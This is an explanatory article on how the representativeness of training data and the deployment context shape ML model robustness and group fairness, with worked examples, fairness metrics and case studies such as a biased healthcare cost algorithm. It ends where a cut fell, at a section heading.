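# How training data representativeness and deployment context determine model robustness and fairness

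## Basic terms: model, system, distribution shift, robustness and fairness

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect examples, such as X-rays labeled with diagnoses or loan applications with a record of who repaid, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until most of its answers on those examples are right. The resulting function is a model, which people then use on new cases. Robustness is how well the model keeps working on those cases. Fairness, in the statistical sense common in the technical literature, is how evenly its errors fall across different groups of people.

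Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 people, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model gets 3% of group A and 20% of group B wrong, which makes 470 errors and an overall accuracy of 95.3%. A customer then uses the same model in a town where the two groups are equal in number. Its accuracy there is 88.5%, although the model and its error rate for each group haven't changed. The same defect, the model's higher error rate on group B, explains both the 17-point gap between the groups, which an auditor will call unfairness, and the 6.8-point drop in overall accuracy, which an engineer will call a lack of robustness.

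The arithmetic is general. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, write a model's overall error as a weighted mix of its group errors:

overall error = (1 − π) × error in group A + π × error in group B

Here π is the share of group B among the people the model is used on. Only π differs between the test and the town, so the overall error changes by the change in π times the gap between the groups: 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 points. A change in the mix can therefore lower accuracy only if there is a gap. In this example, accuracy falls as π rises, reaching 80% when everyone belongs to group B. This is the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. In a town with nobody from group B, accuracy would rise to 97% and the gap would be hidden. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a healthcare risk model. A minority group makes up 10%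 of its training data, which comes from academic medical centers, and 30% of the region where doctors will use it. With the error rates above, accuracy would fall from 95.3% to 91.9%. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) measures robustness in much the same way as the town example, varying the mix of groups in training and always testing on a balanced one.

Gaps in practice can be wider. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets for testing models on real-world changes of setting. In one, the model has to identify land use from satellite images. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. This gap between regions appeared only when the researchers tested on images from later years than those in the training data.

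Some researchers treat fairness and robustness as one property. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a line of work that frames fairness as robustness over subgroups and tries to raise performance on the worst-off one. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) calls worst-case subgroup performance a natural notion of robustness. But the two properties are different, because robustness over subgroups covers only changes in the mix of groups. A new camera that blurs every picture, for example, might raise the error rate to 30% in both groups. The model would then be fair in the sense of having equal error rates, but it would not be robust to the change of camera.

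Some gaps also have little to do with who was in the sample. Koh and colleagues trained models on records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon really had one. The models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who accounted for more than 90% of the stops, and training separate models for the worst-served groups did not narrow the gap. They attribute the gap to noisier records for some groups and places, possibly because of biased policing. More records of the same kind would probably not have helped.

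### Model and system

The model is the trained function that takes an input and returns a score, a label or some text. The system is the model plus everything around it: the threshold (the score above which the system flags, matches or accepts a case), any standing instructions, the interface, the users, their procedures and the monitoring.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" ambiguous. It proposes to draw the boundary at training, so that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. A chatbot's standing instructions, the database it searches and the setting that controls how random its answers are belong to the system. By the same test, a threshold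 belongs to the system, because whoever runs the model can change it without retraining. The distinction can matter in court, as in the Chinese case of AlienChat, which the paper cites. A court convicted AlienChat's developers of producing obscene material and attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

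Sun and colleagues' definition of a system includes only the technical components. A wider definition that includes people and procedures works better for questions of fairness because, as Pfohl and colleagues argue, fairness is "not an inherent property of a model" and depends on how a policy that uses the model affects people's outcomes in a particular place.

The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the developers drew their training data. The target population is the people or cases on which someone will use the system. Whether the training distribution "represents" the target population depends on which of the word's several meanings is intended. The deployment context is the whole setting of use, including the target population, the equipment, the threshold, the users, the consequences of a mistake, and the base rate, which is how common the predicted condition is.

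### Robustness

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases a system meets in use, and a model is robust to a shift if its performance holds up under it. Definitions of robustness that don't specify the shift are not much use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) reports that the only international standard on robustness that the EU has adopted describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real model could do. The paper recommends that developers state what must stay stable and under which changes. A filter that keeps harmful videos away from children should keep letting through only harmless ones, even if it also blocks some acceptable videos. The owner of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms as long as it keeps catching most thieves.

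Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, add a tolerance, which is how much loss the user can accept. They would allow much less for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Together, these parts make the claim that a model is robust checkable. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the two-group model's accuracy is robust to a rise in group B's share from 10% to 12%, which lowers accuracy by about a third of a point, but not to a rise from 10% to 50%.

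A model can be robust and still perform poorly. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) points out that a model with very poor results in both training and testing still counts as robust, because its results are consistent. A model with a 20% error rate in both groups would be exactly 80% accurate in any town, whatever the mix of the two groups.

Resistance to deliberate attack, such as a colored patch that someone places in a scene to confuse a self-driving car, is a separate property called adversarial robustness. Developers try to improve it by training on perturbed inputs, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that this training can either weaken or strengthen a model against ordinary shifts.

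### Kinds of distribution shift

X is the input and Y is the true answer. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) is the distribution of true answers, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given a particular input. The name of a distribution shift depends on which of these change and which stay the same.

**Covariate shift** occurs when P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data contained nothing like it.

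**Base-rate shift**, also called label shift or prior probability shift, occurs when P(Y), how common each condition is, changes but P(X|Y), how each condition looks, does not. People with flu have much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people have flu in July. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes the shift in these terms.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), the link between input and answer. According to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), a common cause in lending is a sudden change in the economy or loan policy. An applicant with the same income and debts as a borrower who repaid last year may now default.

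In a **subpopulation shift**, the proportions of the groups, P(A), change, but the pattern within each group, P(X,Y|A), stays the same. Here the variable A is the group an example belongs to. The town with equal numbers from groups A and B is a case of this shift.

Base-rate shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, since P(Y|X) changes in both. In base-rate shift, the same cough is more likely to mean flu in January than in July, but flu still produces coughs in the same way, so a developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it. This correction doesn't work for concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning method, because nothing the method could have learned from reflects the change.

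The term subpopulation shift applies only when every group was in the training data. When new cases come from a source that contributed no training data, such as a hospital outside the original study, Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a group was present but very rare.

The kinds of shift also overlap. Suppose 10% of group A and 40% of group B have some disease. Going from a nine-to-one mix of A to B to an equal one raises the base rate from 13% to 25%, so this subpopulation shift also changes P(Y), and almost certainly P(X). Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that most real shifts change the inputs, the answers and the relation between them at once. Groh also argues that a distribution shift is only a symptom of some change in how people create,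 collect and select data. That seems right in practice, since nobody could tell from P(X) alone that the clinic had bought a new scanner.

### The confusion matrix and the group fairness measures

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts cases by what the system did and what was true. To fill one in for the two-group example, let the model screen for an eye disease that 20% of each group have, and let it send the people it flags to a specialist. One way to distribute the 470 errors is this:

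| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives: A 1,746, B 160 | False positives: A 216, B 160 |
| Not flagged | False negatives: A 54, B 40 | True negatives: A 6,984, B 640 |

Each of the usual group fairness measures requires some ratio from this table to be equal across groups. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogs these measures and the points of view behind them.

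**Equal flagging rates**, or demographic parity, compares how often the system flags each group, regardless of the true outcomes. Here the system flags 21.8% of group A and 32% of group B. People would care about this measure when the decision is a clear benefit or burden to whoever receives it, such as a college place or a night in jail. The measure is also practical because it doesn't require data on true outcomes. For example, a court that detains a defendant never learns what that defendant would have done if released.

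**Equal false positive rates** means that the system wrongly flags the same share of people without the condition in each group. Here the rates differ, at 3% in group A and 20% in group B. This measure matters to a healthy patient who goes through needless tests, or a defendant who is jailed but would not have reoffended, because they want to know whether their group makes that mistake more likely.

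**Equal false negative rates** means that the model misses the same share of people who have the condition in each group. A model that misses 3% of the sick people in group A and 20% in group B does not meet this criterion. For someone who is losing their sight, the false negative rate matters more than the false positive rate. This criterion is also called equal opportunity, and a system that equalizes both false negative and false positive rates satisfies equalized odds.

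**Equal precision among those flagged**, or predictive parity, means that flagged people are equally likely to have the disease in each group. Here, 89% of flagged people in group A have the disease, compared with half in group B. The difference matters to patients who receive a referral letter and want to know how worried to be. A specialist who notices it may also start to discount letters for group B patients, including the correct ones.

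**Calibration** concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% turn out to have the condition, and likewise for every other score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. Calibration matters to anyone who has to act on the number, such as a patient weighing an operation against a stated risk. Models trained on enough representative, well-measured data tend to be calibrated within groups without any special effort. But a calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave every person in the example a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it could not distinguish people who have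 the condition from people who don't.

The two error rates group people by what is true of them, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* links to the standpoint of the people being judged. Precision and calibration group people by what the system predicted, which reflects the decision-maker's standpoint. Those who favor precision and calibration argue that a doctor or judge knows only the prediction when deciding, so a fair decision can depend only on that, though the patient or defendant may not find this persuasive.

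In the eye-disease example, the choice of fairness measure hardly matters, because the base rates are equal and group B does worse on every measure except calibration, which can't be determined from the table. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalize precision and both error rates at once. This is how the news organization ProPublica could call COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, unfair to Black defendants while its maker called it fair. Both could be right, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

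## What representative training data means and how it is measured

In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen sample could replace a full count of the population. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Statisticians came to accept sampling but never agreed on what makes a sample representative, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller classified the ways people use the word "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) applied their classification to machine learning in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*.

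### Competing meanings

A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, so that a group making up 2% of the population also makes up 2% of the sample. It can also be a sample with good coverage, meaning it includes enough of every kind of person or case, whatever their share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call the miniature "the model train set" and coverage "Noah's Ark".

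Other people use "representative" to mean typical. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which many readers took for a portrait of America. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but they also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left the Black residents out of their results. Chasalow and Levy use the book to show how a "typical" case can express an ideal and exclude people who don't fit it.

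A sample can also be representative for one inference but not others. A researcher could estimate the average length of people's right arms by measuring only people whose left arms are of average length. The estimate would be about right, but the sample would be useless for finding out how much arm length varies. For some purposes even a small, skewed sample is enough, since a few exceptions can refute a claim about everybody.

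Finally, Kruskal and Mosteller found that some people use the word as praise, without evidence. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 9% still simply asserted that their data were representative. Coverage was a much more common idea in these papers (61%) than the miniature (14%). The word "representative" also appears in laws on AI, so its meaning matters outside research too.

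These meanings conflict. Suppose a developer can collect data on 10,000 people from a population in which group B makes up 2%, and that a disease affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B. A miniature of the population would contain 200 people from group B, about 60 of them with the disease, which is a small number for learning what the disease looks like in that group. A sample split equally between the groups would contain about 1,500 such patients. But 20% of that sample would have the disease, compared with 10.4% of the population, so using it to estimate the population's disease rate would give nearly double the true figure.

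Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the conflict on US census records. They trained models to predict income from nine traits, such as age, education and working hours, using samples of about 31,000 Californians. One sample was a miniature of the state's population by age, sex and race. Another was less representative in that sense, because they gave people with unusual combinations of traits a higher chance of selection to improve coverage. On other Californians, the coverage model's squared error was about 5% higher than the miniature model's. However, its predictions differed less between White residents, who made up 62% of the data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. It also did better in 41 of the 50 other places they tried (the remaining states and Puerto Rico), by 4% on average. They found the same pattern when they trained on Massachusetts instead. They used simple linear models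 and one kind of data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

No sample can be a perfect miniature of a population, because it would have to match the population on every trait and every combination of traits. Just 20 yes-or-no traits produce more than a million combinations, and a sample of 10,000 people could include less than 1% of them. The usual alternative is to select people at random, which favors no trait, known or unknown. But random selection guarantees a match only on average, and any one sample can still differ from the population. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman therefore applied "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Machine learning developers often can't use his solution because they work with data that someone else collected for another purpose.

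### How data become unrepresentative

Representativeness depends first on whose data is recorded. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of the US patient groups used for clinical models, in which 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. Recording can also be uneven within a hospital. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* notes that doctors order some laboratory tests, such as lactate measurements, more often for some groups than for others, and that models can inherit the difference. A warning sign may therefore be recorded for one patient but missing for another who is equally sick.

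Developers then remove cases, often for sensible reasons. The census income data above include only people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100 in the past year. People who did no paid work that year are missing, which is fine for studying wages but not for a tool that screens everyone who applies for a benefit. A researcher who collects only tweets containing words from a fixed list will find a higher proportion of hate speech but miss hate speech that uses other words.

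Data also come from a particular time and place. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with death rates from the 1870 census and other sources. Activists replied that figures from a time so close to slavery could not represent a free future. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. Chasalow and Levy conclude from the case that old data may no longer describe the present, and that even data that do describe it may reflect an injustice that nobody should project into the future.

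The last source of error is the measuring instrument. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, its accuracy varies across racial groups because of differences in skin, which has put systematic errors into patients' records. A dataset could therefore include every group in the right proportion and still be wrong about one of them, and adding more patients measured with the same device wouldn't fix this.

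### Measuring the match

The simplest check is to compare the sample with known totals for the population, which statisticians call margins. A developer might compare the share of women and the share of people over 60 with the census, but this misses combinations of sex and age. If half of a population are women and half of each sex are over 60, a sample made up equally of younger women and older men matches both margins but contains no older women.

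For a quantity such as age, researchers can compare the whole distribution in the sample with that in the population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any age, between the share of the sample and the share of the population at or below that age. The earth mover's distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Suppose a sample matches the population except that 2% of it are 40-year-olds who should be 90-year-olds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is then 0.02 and the earth mover's distance is one year (2% of 50 years). Both look small, even if the sample contains nobody aged 90. Other distances compare many variables at once, but they take a lot of computation on large datasets.

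Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish training data from deployment data, a method called adversarial validation. They mix equal numbers of cases from each source, label each case with its source, and test the classifier on cases it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference. The method handles many variables together and doesn't require true answers for the deployment cases. But a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by using a date stamp in the corner of each image, a difference that may not matter. The method also uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift, where the correct answer for the same input changes.

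If the sample doesn't match, importance weights can correct the proportions. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

which is how common such a case is in the target population divided by how common it is in the training data. (The source classifier can supply the weights. If it gives a probability c that a case came from the target population, the weight is c/(1 − c).) In the balanced sample above, each person from group A gets a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 and each person from group B gets 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The weighted disease rate is then 10.4%, as it should be.

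Weighting reduces precision because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative. For the balanced sample it is 5,204, so the correction loses the equivalent of almost half the data. The loss is greater if a developer has the miniature and wants to use the model in a town where the groups are equal in number. Each of the 200 people from group B then gets a weight of 25, so one wrong label in that group counts as 25, and the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to 784.

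Coverage has its own measures, such as entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common. It doesn't depend on sample size, so 20 people split evenly between two groups have the same entropy as 20,000 split evenly. The table below applies some of these measures to three samples of 10,000. The target population is 2% group B, and the source classifier's only input is a person's group.

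| Training sample | People from group B | Entropy | Best possible accuracy of source classifier | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 200 | 0.10 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Balanced | 5,000 | 0.69 | 74% | 5,204 |
| Group A only | 0 | 0 | 51% | 10,000 |

By the classifier measure, the sample with nobody from group B matches the population almost perfectly. Its effective sample size is the full 10,000 because everyone in it has the same weight. Weighting can't help group B, since the sample has no members of that group to weight. Measures of match to the population depend mostly on large groups, so a developer who is worried about a small group should also count its members in the sample.

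A bigger limitation of all these measures except entropy is that they require knowledge of the target population. The developer of a diagnostic tool may not know which hospitals will buy it, let alone who their patients will be in five years. Without that knowledge, the most a developer can do is name a population and show that the data match it. Even this may be impossible if the records leave out the relevant trait. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that representativeness cannot be guaranteed in practice. They recommend monitoring a system while it is in use and, where the risks are high, first running it in "shadow mode", in which nobody acts on its predictions.

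### When the label is wrong

A sample can match its target population in every respect and still produce a harmful model if the label, the answer the model learns to predict, is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome that matters. For example, a court may want to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only who was arrested, which depends partly on where the police patrol.

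The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

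Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine. Accurate predictions of cost were therefore biased predictions of need, and training on more records of Black patients would only have made the model predict their lower costs more precisely.

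A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who see doctors less often may receive fewer diagnoses. The count would tend to understate illness in Black patients, who had fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap may be larger. Black patients were also sicker at the same score on direct measurements, including blood pressure and blood sugar.

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients that differed only in what they predicted. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% of patients. This share rose to 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of total spending than the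 total-cost model's group (12.1% against 16.5%) but a larger share of all chronic illness (14.8% against 10.5%).

The study estimates that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, using the illnesses patients later turned out to have. That information isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can achieve. Changing the label can still produce a large gain. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same sample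 and inputs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that removing inputs can help when no better label is available. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and a second to predict it from 128, which excluded past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the program, and it enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but it is distorted in the same way as the label. The usual advice to give a model all available information depends on the label being right.

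### Judging predictions instead of datasets

Since a well-proportioned dataset guarantees so little, one response is to judge a model's predictions instead of its dataset. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) propose taking the average mismatch between predictions and the truth in a subgroup and subtracting the average mismatch in the whole population. For yes-or-no predictions, if each error counts as one, this is the subgroup's error rate minus the overall error rate. They also apply the subtraction to other measures, such as precision. A model is "transportable" to a new population if the difference there stays within a tolerance chosen by the people involved.

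Morales-Forero and colleagues use HAM10000 as their test case, a widely used collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. Only about 5% of the images are thought to show darker skin, which they regard as roughly proportional to the source population. They trained five image classifiers on it and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, 107 of lighter skin and 58 of darker skin. When the classifier ResNet50 flagged a lesion as malignant, it was correct 90% of the time for lighter skin and 48% of the time for darker skin. The other four classifiers had similar gaps.

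Most of the gap in precision probably comes from the mix of lesions in the test images. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions in lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 in darker skin, and precision falls when the condition is rarer. If malignant lesions had been as common in the darker-skin images as in the lighter-skin ones, ResNet50's precision there would have been about 84%. Morales-Forero and colleagues also take low precision to mean that the models miss cancers in darker skin, but precision measures false alarms. ResNet50 did miss a larger share of cancers in darker skin, 4 of 19 compared with 9 of 79, but with so few cases this could be chance. Because the researchers did not retrain any model with more images of darker skin, the test cannot show that the makeup of HAM10000 caused the differences.

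This measure is flawed because the overall average includes the subgroup, so the score shrinks as the subgroup's share of the population grows. In the earlier town example, where the model's error rates are 3% for group A and 20% for group B, group B's score is 15.3 points if B makes up a tenth of the population, 8.5 points if it makes up half, and zero if everyone belongs to B. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model would fail in the first case and pass in the other two, even though its error rate for group B is the same in all three. Comparing group B directly with group A gives a gap of 17 points wherever both groups are present.

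The proposal is still right that a dataset's proportions can't show how well a model works for each group. But checking predictions requires cases with known answers from where the model will be used. A developer may not have these until late in the process, and a bad result doesn't show which data to collect. The check also depends on those answers being right. The hospital algorithm, for example, would probably have passed if its predictions had been checked against cost.

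## How the share of each group in the training data affects that group's errors

If a model does badly on one group, the obvious remedy is to train it on more examples from that group. How much this helps varies a lot, and with a fixed budget every extra example from one group means one fewer from another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a group's loss, which is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are for that group, such as its error rate. The loss depends on n_g, the number of training examples from the group, and n, the number from all groups together:

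loss for group g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

The σ_g² term shrinks only when the developer adds examples from the group itself. The exponent p determines how fast it shrinks. If p is 0.5, halving the term takes four times as many examples from the group, and if p is 0.2, it takes 32 times as many. The τ_g² term shrinks with every new example, whichever group it comes from. The last term, δ_g, is error that no amount of data removes, for instance because the labels are unreliable or the inputs leave out something important.

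House prices in two cities show how σ and τ differ. Suppose an extra room adds the same amount to the price in both cities, but otherwise identical houses cost more in one of them. Sales in either city help a model learn what a room is worth, but only sales in the expensive city show how expensive it is. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters to the task, σ is zero, and any mix of groups works equally well for the same total amount of data.

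Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on many subsets of different sizes and mixes. The fitted curves followed the overall trends. In a dataset where the model had to tell things that move by air (planes and birds) from things that move by land (cars and horses), τ was about zero, so pictures of vehicles did almost nothing for accuracy on animals. The total number of reviews mattered more for predicting the ratings in book reviews. The individual parameters were less reliable than the curves, because quite different values could fit the same results. The exponent p also differed between groups, for example 0.02 for women and 0.21 for men in a dataset on income, although the paper's theory assumes that it is the same for all groups.

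### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose group A's error rate is 1/√n_A and group B's is 2/√n_B, so B is harder to learn. (This is the formula with p = 0.5 and τ = δ = 0.) The developer can collect at most 10,000 examples, and 90% of the population belongs to group A.

| Share of group B in the training data | Error in A | Error in B | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 1.05% | 6.32% | 1.58% |
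| 27% | 1.17% | 3.85% | 1.44% |
| 50% | 1.41% | 2.83% | 1.56% |
| 80% | 2.24% | 2.24% | 2.24% |

Average error is lowest when group B's share of the training data is larger than its share of the population. In a proportional sample, group A already has so many examples that one more from group B lowers average error six times as much as one more from group A. Rolf and colleagues show that average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. Here that gives group B about 27%. Even if B were no harder to learn than A, its best share would be 19%, nearly twice its share of the population.

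Equal error rates require group B to make up 80% of the training data, because it needs four times as many examples as group A to reach the same error. An even split achieves neither aim but is still a reasonable choice, because its average error is slightly lower than the proportional sample's and its error on group B is less than half as large. As group B's share rises from 10% to 50%, the average error hardly changes, but group B's error falls a great deal. Rolf and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data, where average loss was nearly flat over the middle range of mixes and rose sharply only when a group almost disappeared, for example when images of patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of a set of skin images.

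Because of the floor δ, equalizing error rates can raise one group's error rate by much more than it lowers the other's. If group B had a floor of 3%, equal error rates would require giving it 96% of the examples, and both groups would then have an error rate of 5.0%. Compared with an even split, group B's error rate would be 0.8 points lower and group A's would be 3.6 points higher.

### Groups whose share makes little difference

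A group's own examples sometimes matter less than the worked example assumes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did better on men than on women in all three X-ray collections where the comparison was possible, and worse on age groups with fewer images. Training share seems to explain these gaps, but the study did not test this by varying the share.

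In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models on sets of X-rays in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, and tested them on equal numbers of women and men. For some diseases, the share of women had a strong effect. But for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models did better on men in the NIH collection even when every training image came from a woman, while in the CheXpert collection they did better on women.

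Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image did not close the gap, which is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that breast tissue causes it by obscuring the lungs. A physical difference should also have produced similar gaps in both collections. For pneumothorax, however, large gaps appeared whenever Weng and colleagues tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained the model on. This suggests a problem with the NIH images or their labels, which more training images of women would not fix.

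The effect of a group's share of the training data can also differ between traits, even in the same images. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) varied the proportions of each sex and age group in training sets drawn from a large archive of skin images. The performance gaps between men and women came mainly from imbalance in the training data, but the model did best on younger patients regardless of the training mix.

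In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated what determines how much a model's accuracy on a group changes with that group's share of the training data. They used four datasets: handwritten digits colored red or green, chest X-rays, the HAM10000 skin images and online comments. They trained each model on a random part of the data, then trained it further on sets of a fixed size in which a chosen group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The groups were defined by traits such as a patient's sex, the angle of an X-ray or whether a comment mentioned religion. For each trait, they fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of the group's share. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%.

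The slopes in the three real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. Retraining the whole model gave a slope of 0.129 for the source of a skin image, 0.094 for whether a comment mentioned sexual orientation, and only 0.004 for sex in the chest X-rays. Retraining only the last layer, a common approach that takes less compute, gave no slope above about 0.02.

Three common explanations did not consistently account for why some groups gained more than others from a larger share of the training data: the group was rare in the original data, the model did badly on it at first, or one answer was much more common than the other within it. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original data, but the model hardly improved on them as their share rose. In the online comments, initial accuracy and the imbalance between answers both correlated strongly with the gains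 (about 0.93 and 0.95 in absolute value), but in the skin images both correlations were below 0.07.

Alloula and colleagues instead propose the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the last layer turns that list into an answer. According to this hypothesis, if the network represents two groups in much the same way, their shares of the training data don't matter, because what it learns from one group carries over to the other. If it represents them differently, it needs examples of each.

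In the digit example, the network had to tell odd digits from even ones. It represented red and green digits almost identically, and its accuracy on each color did not depend on that color's share of the training data. Its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart, and its accuracy on each of these groups fell sharply as the group's share fell. The groups had the same size, the same mix of odd and even digits and the same initial accuracy, so none of the three common explanations could have predicted this difference.

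To measure separation, the researchers compare cases that have the same true answer and calculate the total variation distance between the two groups. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the groups look identical to the model and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They prove that if the distance is at most ε for each answer, then for two models that differ only in the mix of groups in their training data,

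difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

The proof assumes a yes-or-no task, a fixed internal representation with only the last layer retrained, and the same test distribution for both models. It guarantees that the mix matters little when the groups are barely separated, but it doesn't establish how much the mix matters when they are well separated. The limit it gives is also loose. For most groups it was between 0 and 25 points, while retraining the last layer changed results by at most about 2 points. For the skin images the limit was above 50 points, probably because small samples inflate the estimated distance, even between groups drawn at random.

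The better evidence for the hypothesis is that separation and sensitivity were correlated in all three real datasets. They were also correlated when the researchers retrained the whole model or trained it from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. In a preliminary experiment, a penalty reduced separation in the chest X-ray model by 13%, and the effect of the mix fell from one percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the mix may have stopped mattering partly because the model had become worse at the task.

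The method can still help choose which traits to balance. In two large pretrained X-ray models, separation was greatest for imaging traits, such as the view and whether the scanner was portable. An even split on these traits raised accuracy by about 3 points compared with leaving a group out. An even split by sex or race made little difference.

### Unbalanced mixes that match an even split

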